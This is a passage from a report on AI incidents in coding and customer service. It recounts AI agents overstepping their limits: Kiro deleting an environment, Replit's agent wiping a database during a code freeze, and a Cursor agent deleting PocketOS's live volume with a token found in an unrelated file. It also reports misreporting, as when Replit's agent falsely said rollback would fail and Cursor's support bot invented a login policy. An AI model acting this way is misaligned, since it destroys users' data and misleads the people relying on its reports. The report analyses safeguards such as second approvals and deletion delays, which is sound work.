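*Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026), published by Wiz in August, attributed the flaw to Copilot Autofix, a GitHub feature that suggests repairs for security problems. The commit listed Autofix as a co-author, and the article said an AI assistant had replaced a safe pattern with an unsafe one. This account suited Wiz, which sells an AI agent for finding flaws, because it described that agent finding another AI's mistake within days.

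The Hacker News, a security news site, then checked the individual commits and found that a Snowflake engineer had written the vulnerable section, while Copilot had made other changes. Wiz corrected its article. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, confirmed that Copilot had contributed code to the pull request but had not created the lines that caused the vulnerability. He said that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough."

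Luttwak stood by a second claim, that an AI scanner had examined the vulnerable lines and missed the flaw. Wiz said in its corrected account that GitHub Advanced Security, a set of tools for finding vulnerabilities, scanned the final version of the pull request, including the vulnerable file, and produced no alert. GitHub blames human error and disputes that Copilot reviewed the vulnerable lines.

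Both companies could be right, because a scan and a review are different things. A scanner searches code for patterns that its makers have defined as dangerous, while an AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and comments on it, as Copilot did at Moonwell. The two are easy to confuse because GitHub sells both and has used the Copilot name widely. If only the scanner examined the file, then no language model "approved" the flaw. The case would still be a failure of automated checking, since the scanner missed a well-known type of vulnerability, but it would be much less useful for judging how well AI reviews code than the first headlines suggested.

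The Snowflake correction also bears on Moonwell, because both accusations rested on the same kind of credit line. The Snowflake accusation collapsed when somebody checked which commit contained the faulty lines. Most people who blamed Claude for Moonwell's loss don't appear to have made that check. Claude may still be at fault, but the missing check is a good reason not to classify the case as a bug written by AI.

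### How often do AI reviewers miss faults?

Two cases can't show how often review fails. To measure that, researchers give a reviewer code with known faults and count how many it reports. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot this way on code from open-source projects with labelled vulnerabilities. Copilot frequently missed serious ones, including SQL injection, in which text from a stranger becomes part of a database command. (Snowflake's flaw was closely related.) Most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and typing errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is better evidence about the tools of 2025 than about current ones.

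A reviewer's instructions also seem to make a large difference. In a blogger's test of about 3,000 trials, a model reviewing its own work caught 13% of the critical failures when it wasn't prompted to look for them, and all of them when asked what could break. The test was not peer reviewed, and the exact percentages may not hold for other models or code. A perfect score is also less impressive if the model raises many false alarms, because programmers soon stop reading a reviewer that objects to everything.

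Snowflake's flaw, however, fits the same pattern. An automated scan of the pull request found nothing, but an AI agent told to break in found the flaw and exploited it. The agent changed its approach when its first attempt failed, and it could test its suspicion on the live job, which reviewers can rarely do. A request to "review this change" invites comments on the change, such as a missing check for negative numbers. Asking "How could this upgrade lose our customers' money?" would have directed Moonwell's reviewer to the prices, though nobody can say whether Copilot would have noticed the missing factor.

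### How often is AI-written code vulnerable?

Most of the widely quoted figures come from companies that sell products or services to address the problem. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks that could be solved safely or unsafely. It reported in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* that 45% of the solutions contained a known type of vulnerability. That figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code, because some tasks, such as adding a column to a spreadsheet program, offer little opportunity to create a security hole.

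CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 open-source pull requests that AI had helped to write with 150 written by people. In its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025), the AI group had about 1.7 times as many problems per pull request. The company sorted the pull requests by visible signs of AI involvement, such as credit lines. Under that method, a vulnerability from Snowflake's engineer would have counted toward the AI group's total. The method can also count AI code as human, since programmers can paste in code from a chatbot without crediting it.

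Surveys are even weaker evidence. Aikido, another security vendor, surveyed 450 developers and security staff for its *State of AI in Security & Development 2026*, and about one in five reported a serious incident linked to AI-generated code. Respondents decided for themselves which incidents were serious and what had caused them. If asked in February, Moonwell's staff might well have blamed AI-generated code for their loss, as might anyone who had read the news that week.

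Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, which traces vulnerabilities in public databases to the commits that introduced them and looks for signs of an AI tool. It attributed 35 of the vulnerabilities published in March 2026 to AI-written code, compared with 6 in January and 15 in February. These are confirmed flaws in software that people use, so they are better evidence than test tasks. The count is bound to be too low, because many tools leave no trace. But like the incident counts, it can rise because people use the tools more, so it can't show that AI writes worse code than people do. The databases also receive thousands of new vulnerabilities every month, nearly all with no known link to AI.

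None of these figures measures how often a fault gets through review and then harms someone, and companies rarely publish how many faulty changes their reviewers stopped.

### Why several reviewers can miss the same fault

In Amazon's Kiro outage, an agent's change went live without a second person's approval, while Moonwell had many approvals. The faults in both cases were hard for reviewers to see, so Moonwell's approvals don't show that the people who gave them were careless.

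A reviewer usually looks at a diff, which shows the lines that a pull request adds and removes. Moonwell's diff connected a token to a price source, and the code was valid. To notice the fault, a reviewer had to know that this source returned an amount of ether and that the lending contracts expected dollars. A number in a program doesn't come with its unit, so 1.12 ether and 1.12 dollars look the same. Rekt argues that a human might have doubted a cbETH price of $1.12 and that an AI would not, but that price probably didn't appear in the diff. The oracle produced it only when the code ran, and apparently nobody ran the code and checked the result before the vote.

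The reviewers at Snowflake would have needed to know why the old code passed the title through a separate variable. This step keeps strangers from running commands, but it looks needless to anyone who doesn't know that, and the removed lines, as Nagli reproduces them, contain no comment explaining it. An engineer who removes the step may believe she is improving the code, and her reviewer sees a shorter version that works the same way unless a title contains a malicious command. A comment above the old lines saying that outsiders control this text would have given everyone who read the diff, including an AI reviewer, a reason to stop.

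Adding reviewers helps little if they all tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that each of four reviewers misses a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all four will miss it in 0.3⁴ of cases, or 0.8%. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as not knowing which unit the price source uses, all four will miss it in 30% of cases, the same rate as a single reviewer. Moonwell's human reviewers, Copilot and Claude all worked from the same code, and none of them seems to have compared the resulting price with the market price. The voters were probably in a worse position to catch the fault, since few token holders read the code behind a proposal. Those who voted for it because they trusted the earlier reviews provided no further check.

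People can also check code less carefully when somebody else has already looked at it. Commenting on the Moonwell case, Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin said AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good". This is plausible and fits the earlier research in which people accepted automated recommendations without much scrutiny. But Moonwell's reviewers haven't said how much Copilot's comments influenced them, so it is a guess that this happened there. They might have missed the fault just as easily without AI, as Pashov's remark about senior developers implies.

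Moonwell lacked a test that compared the oracle's output with the market price. Such a test would have used information that the reviewers didn't have, and its result wouldn't have depended on whether the formula looked right, who wrote it or how many people had approved it.

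## What happens when an agent changes live systems without a second approval?

Several reviewers missed the fault at Moonwell, but in four other cases no second person had to approve an agent's action before it took effect. Agents deleted parts of live systems at Amazon, at Replit's customer SaaStr and at PocketOS, a small software company. At Meta, an agent published advice that the employee using it had not approved. All of these agents used access that people had given them or left where they could find it.

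### The two-person rule and inherited permissions

Many companies require a second person to approve any change an engineer makes to a live system. The rule guards against mistakes as much as fraud. An engineer who has spent hours tracing a fault may type the wrong server name, and a colleague who reads the command may notice.

A merge rule can require a second approval for code changes, but it doesn't cover commands that engineers type directly into a live system, such as those that restart a server or delete a disk. The cloud provider checks only whether the engineer's role, a named set of permissions, allows the action. Unless someone has added an approval step, asking a colleague first is only a custom.

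An agent on an engineer's computer often uses the engineer's login. Suppose an engineer at a payroll firm asks an agent why a monthly report runs slowly. She logged in to the firm's cloud account that morning, so her command line holds a temporary key, which the agent's commands also use. If the agent concludes that the database needs rebuilding and sends a command to delete it, the cloud provider checks the key, confirms that her role allows deletion and carries out the command. The firm gave her that permission expecting her to talk to a colleague before using it, but nothing makes the agent do the same.

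Some agents ask their user before they act. This helps, but the user set the task and wants it finished, so the user's approval counts only as the first, and the two-person rule still requires a second from someone else.

### Kiro deletes an environment at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, went down in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data on which the service runs. Rebuilding an environment from scratch can be a sensible way to repair a test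 copy, but customers of a live service have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denying that AI was the cause. It said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

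These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and its reply did not address whether Kiro had deleted the environment. Both sides agree that the agent worked with an engineer's permissions, but they disagree about the cause. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action, and an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an ordinary tool deletes what someone tells it to delete, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources claim that anyone told Kiro to delete anything.

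It is unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer before the deletion. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that it didn't ask or that nobody read the question closely. If the engineer approved that exact step, he shares more of the responsibility than the headlines implied.

The same employee mentioned at least two outages, and three colleagues linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the other event affected only internal tools or another part of Amazon, but too little is known about it to count it as a case.

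After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". That phrase could mean that a colleague must approve each change (the two-person rule), or that a colleague must approve an engineer's access before she gets it. Under the second reading, an agent could still delete an environment without a colleague's approval if its user had obtained her access properly.

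### Amazon's meeting in March

Three weeks after that reply, Amazon disputed another report. Its shopping website and app had failed for nearly six hours in early March, leaving customers unable to pay, see prices or open their accounts. Users sent more than 22,000 reports to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The outage was one of four serious incidents on the site within a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president for the shop's technology, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

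The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for the meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, citing the newspaper's comparison of two versions of the note. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, which would have been a two-person rule for AI work.

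Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate advice. Its reasoning seems to be that its systems should have contained an engineer's mistake, whatever its cause. That is a fair point about the size of the outage, but the advice is still relevant.

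It is unclear how much the meeting changed. Amazon confirms that it fixed the fault behind the incident and updated its internal guidance. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The sign-off rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, in which case both the newspaper's account of the note and Amazon's account of its policy are correct.

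In February, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. By November, the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of AI use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). An engineer under less pressure to use an agent may be more willing to take over a risky job from it, though the revision doesn't add a check.

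### Replit's agent during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. The app's database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had put a code freeze in place, but the agent ran a database command that deleted the live records.

Software companies usually enforce a freeze with a lock that rejects new changes until someone with authority lifts it. Lemkin's freeze was only text in a conversation. The agent still had access to the live database after he wrote the instruction, so the freeze would work only if the model followed it every time. Replit also didn't yet separate the database used for building an app from the one used by the app's customers, so a command that would have been a nuisance on test data ran on real records.

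Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because he might have given up the records or rebuilt them by hand. An agent may be unable to see its platform's backups, but it can still sound as certain about them as if it had checked. After a deletion, it is safer to use the platform's own tools or ask its staff to find out whether the data can be recovered.

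Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and build a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. These measures stop the agent from being able to do such damage. That is safer than giving it a firmer instruction, especially since a newer model also wiped the database when Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M recreated the incident.

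### A token for web addresses deletes PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that also worked on Moonwell's pull request. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

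The agent's task didn't include a key for this, but the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. Crane had created this one to add and remove web addresses for his services. The agent sent it to Railway with a one-line request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane says it took nine seconds.

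Kiro worked with the role its user had that day, but this agent picked up a permission that its user had forgotten or had never known about. An engineer who lists what she has allowed her agent to do will miss such permissions, because the agent can use any key it finds on the machine.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted and that each one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or to one environment within it. PocketOS's token had the widest access available, covering everything in the account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

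Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be restricted, but part of his complaint is still valid. Apart from a system for outside apps, the levels that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database. But Crane presumably also needed to manage the addresses of his live services, and a token restricted to the live environment would apparently still have allowed the deletion.

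Railway's design removed another chance to stop the loss. Someone who deleted a volume in the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and without confirmation. This made some sense when only scripts used the API, since a script does what a programmer has written and usually tested, but an agent can compose a new request on the spot.

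The volume and its backups were no longer visible, so PocketOS had to use a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. It keeps further backups off site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the database "apparently in full", and Crane shared the news on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Many people still share his earlier post as the story of a destroyed database, but he wrote it before the recovery. Restoring the data did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

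Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups themselves.

Crane's post is also known for what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken the rules it was given. Replit's agent had told Lemkin that it had panicked. Such statements are poor evidence of a motive. A language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, and it would probably write an equally fluent one if the real reason were different. The request that reached Railway is much better evidence, and both companies agree on what it contained.

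### Meta's agent gives advice and a colleague follows it

In the Meta incident of March 2026, an employee asked an AI agent for help with a technical question, and the agent posted its advice where a colleague could read it, without the employee's approval. The colleague followed the advice. As a result, for almost two hours, employees could see data that they had no permission to see, though no data was deleted.

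This incident is classified as one in which a person acted on the agent's output. The agent's only unapproved step was publishing the wrong advice, which exposed no data by itself. The colleague exposed the data by making a change with his own permissions. In Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, a person also acted on an agent's output, so restricting what the agents could change would not have prevented either incident.

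The missing approval still mattered because the employee might have spotted the error if she had read the advice first. Meta said that a footer marked the reply as automated and that the colleague knew it came from a bot. But such a label doesn't show whether the employee has checked the answer. A reader who assumes she has may treat his own decision as the second approval when it is the first.

### Authority, missing checks and ways back

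| Case | Whose authority made the harmful step possible | Check that was missing | Could anyone undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's own access to the live database | A lock to enforce the freeze | Yes, the user rolled the database back |
| Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than intended | A second person's approval | The service returned after about 13 hours |
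| Meta, March 2026 | The colleague's own permissions | The first employee's approval of the post, and a test of the advice | Meta could close the access, but not take back what people had seen |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token left in a file | A confirmation or delay at the hosting company | Yes, the hosting company recovered the data within three days |

A second approval would probably have worked better in the three deletions than it did at Moonwell. Moonwell's reviewers had to know which unit a price source used, whereas a colleague needs no such knowledge to object to an agent's request to delete a live service's environment. This makes destructive commands comparatively easy for a person to check, as long as the request is readable. The PocketOS request wasn't readable because it identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A tired colleague might have mistaken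 the volume for the staging copy, as the agent apparently did. Crane suggests requiring the person who approves a deletion to type the volume's name, which would address this problem if the name shows which system the volume belongs to.

Lemkin was working alone, though, and a company as small as PocketOS may have nobody free to approve commands on a Friday afternoon. A delay is a better safeguard for them because it gives the same person time to check again. Under Railway's current rule, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself within minutes of discovering it, and the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday.

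A delay protects data better than it protects a running service. Cost Explorer would have gone down as soon as its environment stopped, even if Amazon had kept every file, so that command had to be checked before it ran. Neither a delay nor a backup helps once people have read something they shouldn't have. If the colleague at Meta had tried the change on a copy that contained no real data, he could have discovered the exposure before it affected anyone's records.

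An engineer who must approve two hundred harmless commands a day will soon approve them without reading, and may then approve a harmful deletion the same way. This is a good argument for Treadwell's idea of adding friction only around the most critical systems. It also means the company has to decide in advance which commands are dangerous and remove them from the agent's permissions, including the permissions attached to old tokens in forgotten files.

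## How do customer-service agents mishandle complaints and requests for a human?

A customer-service program can do damage just by answering a customer, who may buy a ticket, drop a claim or cancel a subscription after reading the answer. Kiro and the agent at PocketOS did damage by changing a system, but most of the well-documented customer-service programs were chatbots with few or no tools.

### What happens in an automated service contact

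Suppose a customer of a broadband company writes, "I've paid for the fast line since May and I'm still on the slow one." The company's system first has to recognise what this is: a fault report, probably a request for money back, and a complaint. It then looks for the policy that applies, such as the rule on refunds for slow service. Next it answers her or, if it has the tools, credits her account. It decides whether to pass her to a person, and finally it closes the case. It can fail at every step:

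| Step | What can go wrong for this customer |
|---|---|
| Recognise the issue | The system files her message as a question about broadband speeds |
| Find the policy | It retrieves last year's refund rule, or finds no rule and makes one up |
| Answer or act | It promises a refund that the company doesn't give, or credits the wrong account |
| Decide whether to escalate | It keeps answering after she asks for a person, or puts her in a queue that nobody has time to clear |
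| Close the case | It marks the case as solved because she stopped replying |

An early mistake tends to make later steps go wrong. If the system mistakes a customer's complaint for a question, it can answer the question correctly, close the case without involving a person, and leave the company to count the case as a quick success in its statistics.

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon separated incidents in which nobody could intervene in time from those in which an intervention or a handoff to a person failed, because users had different options in each case. A customer who types "agent" for the third time has already intervened and needs the system to respond.

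### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement fare. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the website chatbot's answer that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price.

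The answer was false, and it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence of whether the employee mentioned the rule on late applications.

Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada says it also provided a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The complaint reached a person, but escalation also requires someone with the authority to resolve the case, and nobody who replied used that authority in Moffatt's favour.

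Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

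Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but couldn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt's conduct was also consistent with relying on the chatbot, since they had asked about the discount before flying and applied for it promptly. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never filed the relevant part.

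The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes. The decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors that both reduced Moffatt's damages, which should have been $670.88 based on the fares and taxes it lists.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it before the public release of ChatGPT. The decision therefore doesn't support the common use of the case as an example of AI hallucination, in which a language model makes something up. An older program that returns prepared answers would have given the same reply if somebody had typed in the wrong rule or forgotten to update it. The case belongs with the pre-agent chatbots, and is better evidence of how a company treats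 a customer its software has misled than of how a modern agent goes wrong.

### Cursor's support bot explains a fault as a policy

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor kept logging some programmers out when they switched devices. One of them emailed customer support and received a reply written by a language model and signed "Sam". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the reply called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the email described the supposed limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

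The programmer posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers, and other users reported that they were cancelling. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" but gives no number. Many programmers use both a laptop and a desktop computer, so the invented rule would have given them a reason to leave by making the subscription far less useful.

Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue, began to label AI replies to support emails, and fixed the logouts. The logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. This created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

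Sam's first mistake was to treat a customer's report of a fault as a question about the rules. This is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because a fault needs an engineer, and explaining it as a policy suggests that nothing needs fixing. If later customers had received the same explanation and believed it, their reports would also have looked like solved cases, and the engineers might have remained unaware of the fault. It was discovered because one customer distrusted the reply enough to ask other users in public. Customers of an electricity supplier rarely have a forum where thousands of people can compare their experiences within hours.

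Labelling the replies lets customers know that they may want a second opinion, but it doesn't make the replies more accurate. A stricter design would let the bot state a policy only if it could link to the document that contains it, and would otherwise send the case to an employee. The system would also have to compare the answer with the linked text, because Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right document and still contradicted it.

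### Callers who cannot get past the Social Security bot

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 74 million people. In April 2025, it put an AI phone bot on its national helpline. The bot answers common questions and can connect callers to an employee.

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee. He called to ask how to prevent overpayments to his son, which the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving prepared answers to general questions, and pressing keys had no effect. He reached an employee only after the bot seemed to malfunction.

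Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested such a bot under the previous administration and judged it wasn't ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then its chief information officer, said her team had wanted to clean up the policy data first so the answers would be consistent and accurate. These officials may well have political reasons to criticise their successors, but a later audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), supports their description of a bot with prepared answers. It reports that the bot responds to 74 frequently asked questions. Those answers can help a caller who has lost her Medicare card, but they were unlikely to cover McGing's question, so the quality of his call depended on how quickly the bot detected this and transferred him to a person.

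AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, tested Social Security's phone bot with about 25 calls and reported the results in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls, the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme with different rules. When one caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot referred her to the website. When she asked again, it told her how to apply online and when to say "agent". AARP calls the test unscientific and doesn't say how many of the calls went wrong.

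Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP about failures at other steps. When one client asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the bot talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. With other clients, the bot treated their questions as answered and hung up. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, so these examples may not describe the present system.

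Some complaints about the Social Security Administration's phone system continued into 2026. A disability-rights group interviewed 52 lawyers and disability specialists and found that the system often misunderstood callers who had to explain their problem aloud before they could reach a person, according to Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026). An agency spokesperson called the research "biased". The interviews can't show how often this happens, because lawyers mostly hear from people whose cases have gone badly, but they do show who has the most trouble with a spoken menu. Dama's clients include people with mental illness or cognitive problems, who may need a trained employee to help them work out what to ask.

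None of these reports traces a lost payment to the bot. The most serious harm in AARP's article happened to Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in remote Alaska. The agency had paused her payments because her old bank account was closed. She couldn't reach an employee by phone, and she says the callback she requested never came. A senator's office eventually solved the problem. Her case is evidence that employees were hard to reach, but AARP doesn't say that the bot blocked her.

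### Did the bot shorten the wait?

The Social Security Administration has the most detailed public figures of any deployer discussed here. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), it served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. The average speed of answer fell to 7 minutes by September. The inspector general checked the published figures, found them accurate and concluded that service had improved.

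The average speed of answer, however, understates how long callers wait. The agency offers a callback to anyone who faces more than five minutes on hold, and it counts each caller who accepts as having waited zero minutes. If one caller holds for 20 minutes and three others accept a callback that comes an hour later, the average speed of answer is 5 minutes, although nobody got through in less than 20. In 2025, 23.8 million callers received a callback, while 9.3 million held for an employee.

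The difference could be large. In June 2025, the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The audit's other measures still show real progress over the year:

| Average time | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
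| Wait on hold | 51 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 1 hour 49 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

These averages leave out about 25 million calls that ended without any service. Some callers gave up, some missed the callback and others heard a message asking them to try later. The agency also cancels any callback its staff haven't made by the end of the day, so a caller may stay near her phone all week, believing she is still in the queue.

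Automation appears to account for the entire 65% increase in callers served. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, or roughly 3.6 million of 41 million callers in the earlier year and 35 million of 68 million in the later one. The number served by employees therefore fell from about 38 million to 33 million. The comparison is rough because the inspector general didn't audit the 2024 figures, and until April 2025 the agency counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, which may have inflated the later total.

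Nobody knows how many of those 35 million callers got what they needed. The agency offers a survey after calls, and 87% of respondents said it had solved their problem at the first contact. But callers who deal only with the automated system don't get the survey. They can comment on the agency's website, but people who phoned because they couldn't use the website are unlikely to do that. A simple check would be to count how many of the callers "handled" by the bot called again within a week.

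It is also hard to tell how much the bot shortened the wait for other callers. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when the agency began moving about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones. The bot had been answering calls since April. Calls the bot completes do relieve the staff, and the inspector general credits both the new phone system and the extra employees. The audit didn't examine whether service at the local offices suffered.

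The agency now reports better results. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, compared with 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024, and states that automated routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* (2026) reports that the agency also reassigned nearly 2,600 employees to support the helpline that year. In The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026), Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, says that such a dramatic improvement "strains credulity" after the staff cuts. Her doubt is reasonable, but she offered no better figures.

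### Commonwealth Bank cuts the staff who take over

An AI agent can transfer a caller to a human only if someone is available to answer. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to The Market Online, the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* gives the employees' account that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

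The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. It apologised to the employees, who could stay, move to another role in the bank or leave with a payment.

The bank didn't mention the voice bot's performance in its statement, though the story is often told as proof that the bot failed. Calls can rise because a bot gives poor answers and people ring again, or because more customers have a problem, in which case staff might have been even busier without the bot. Distinguishing these causes would require knowing how many calls the bot completed and how many of those callers rang back. Neither the bank's statement nor the union's account includes those numbers.

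The documented harm was to the 45 employees, who spent weeks not knowing whether they would keep their jobs. There is no comparable evidence about customers, such as how long they waited. Managers chose to cut the jobs based on a forecast of what the bot would do, so this was a planning mistake by people.

Such a mistake can still ruin escalation. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls a week, expects its bot to resolve 2,000 and keeps enough staff for the other 8,000. If the bot resolves only 500 and total calls rise to 10,500, the staff face 10,000 calls, 25% more than the bank planned for. Even if the bot recognises every caller who needs a person, those callers join a queue that grows all day. The Social Security Administration had a similar shortage. Its helpline staff shrank from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025, and it then had to borrow people from its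 local offices.

### When an agent files a complaint as an enquiry

Banks and insurers in the UK and Australia must answer complaints by a deadline. Under DISP, the complaint rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm normally has eight weeks to send its final response. Australia's Regulatory Guide 271, issued by the country's securities regulator, allows 30 days for most complaints. Both define a complaint broadly as an expression of dissatisfaction, so the customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint" or fill in a form.

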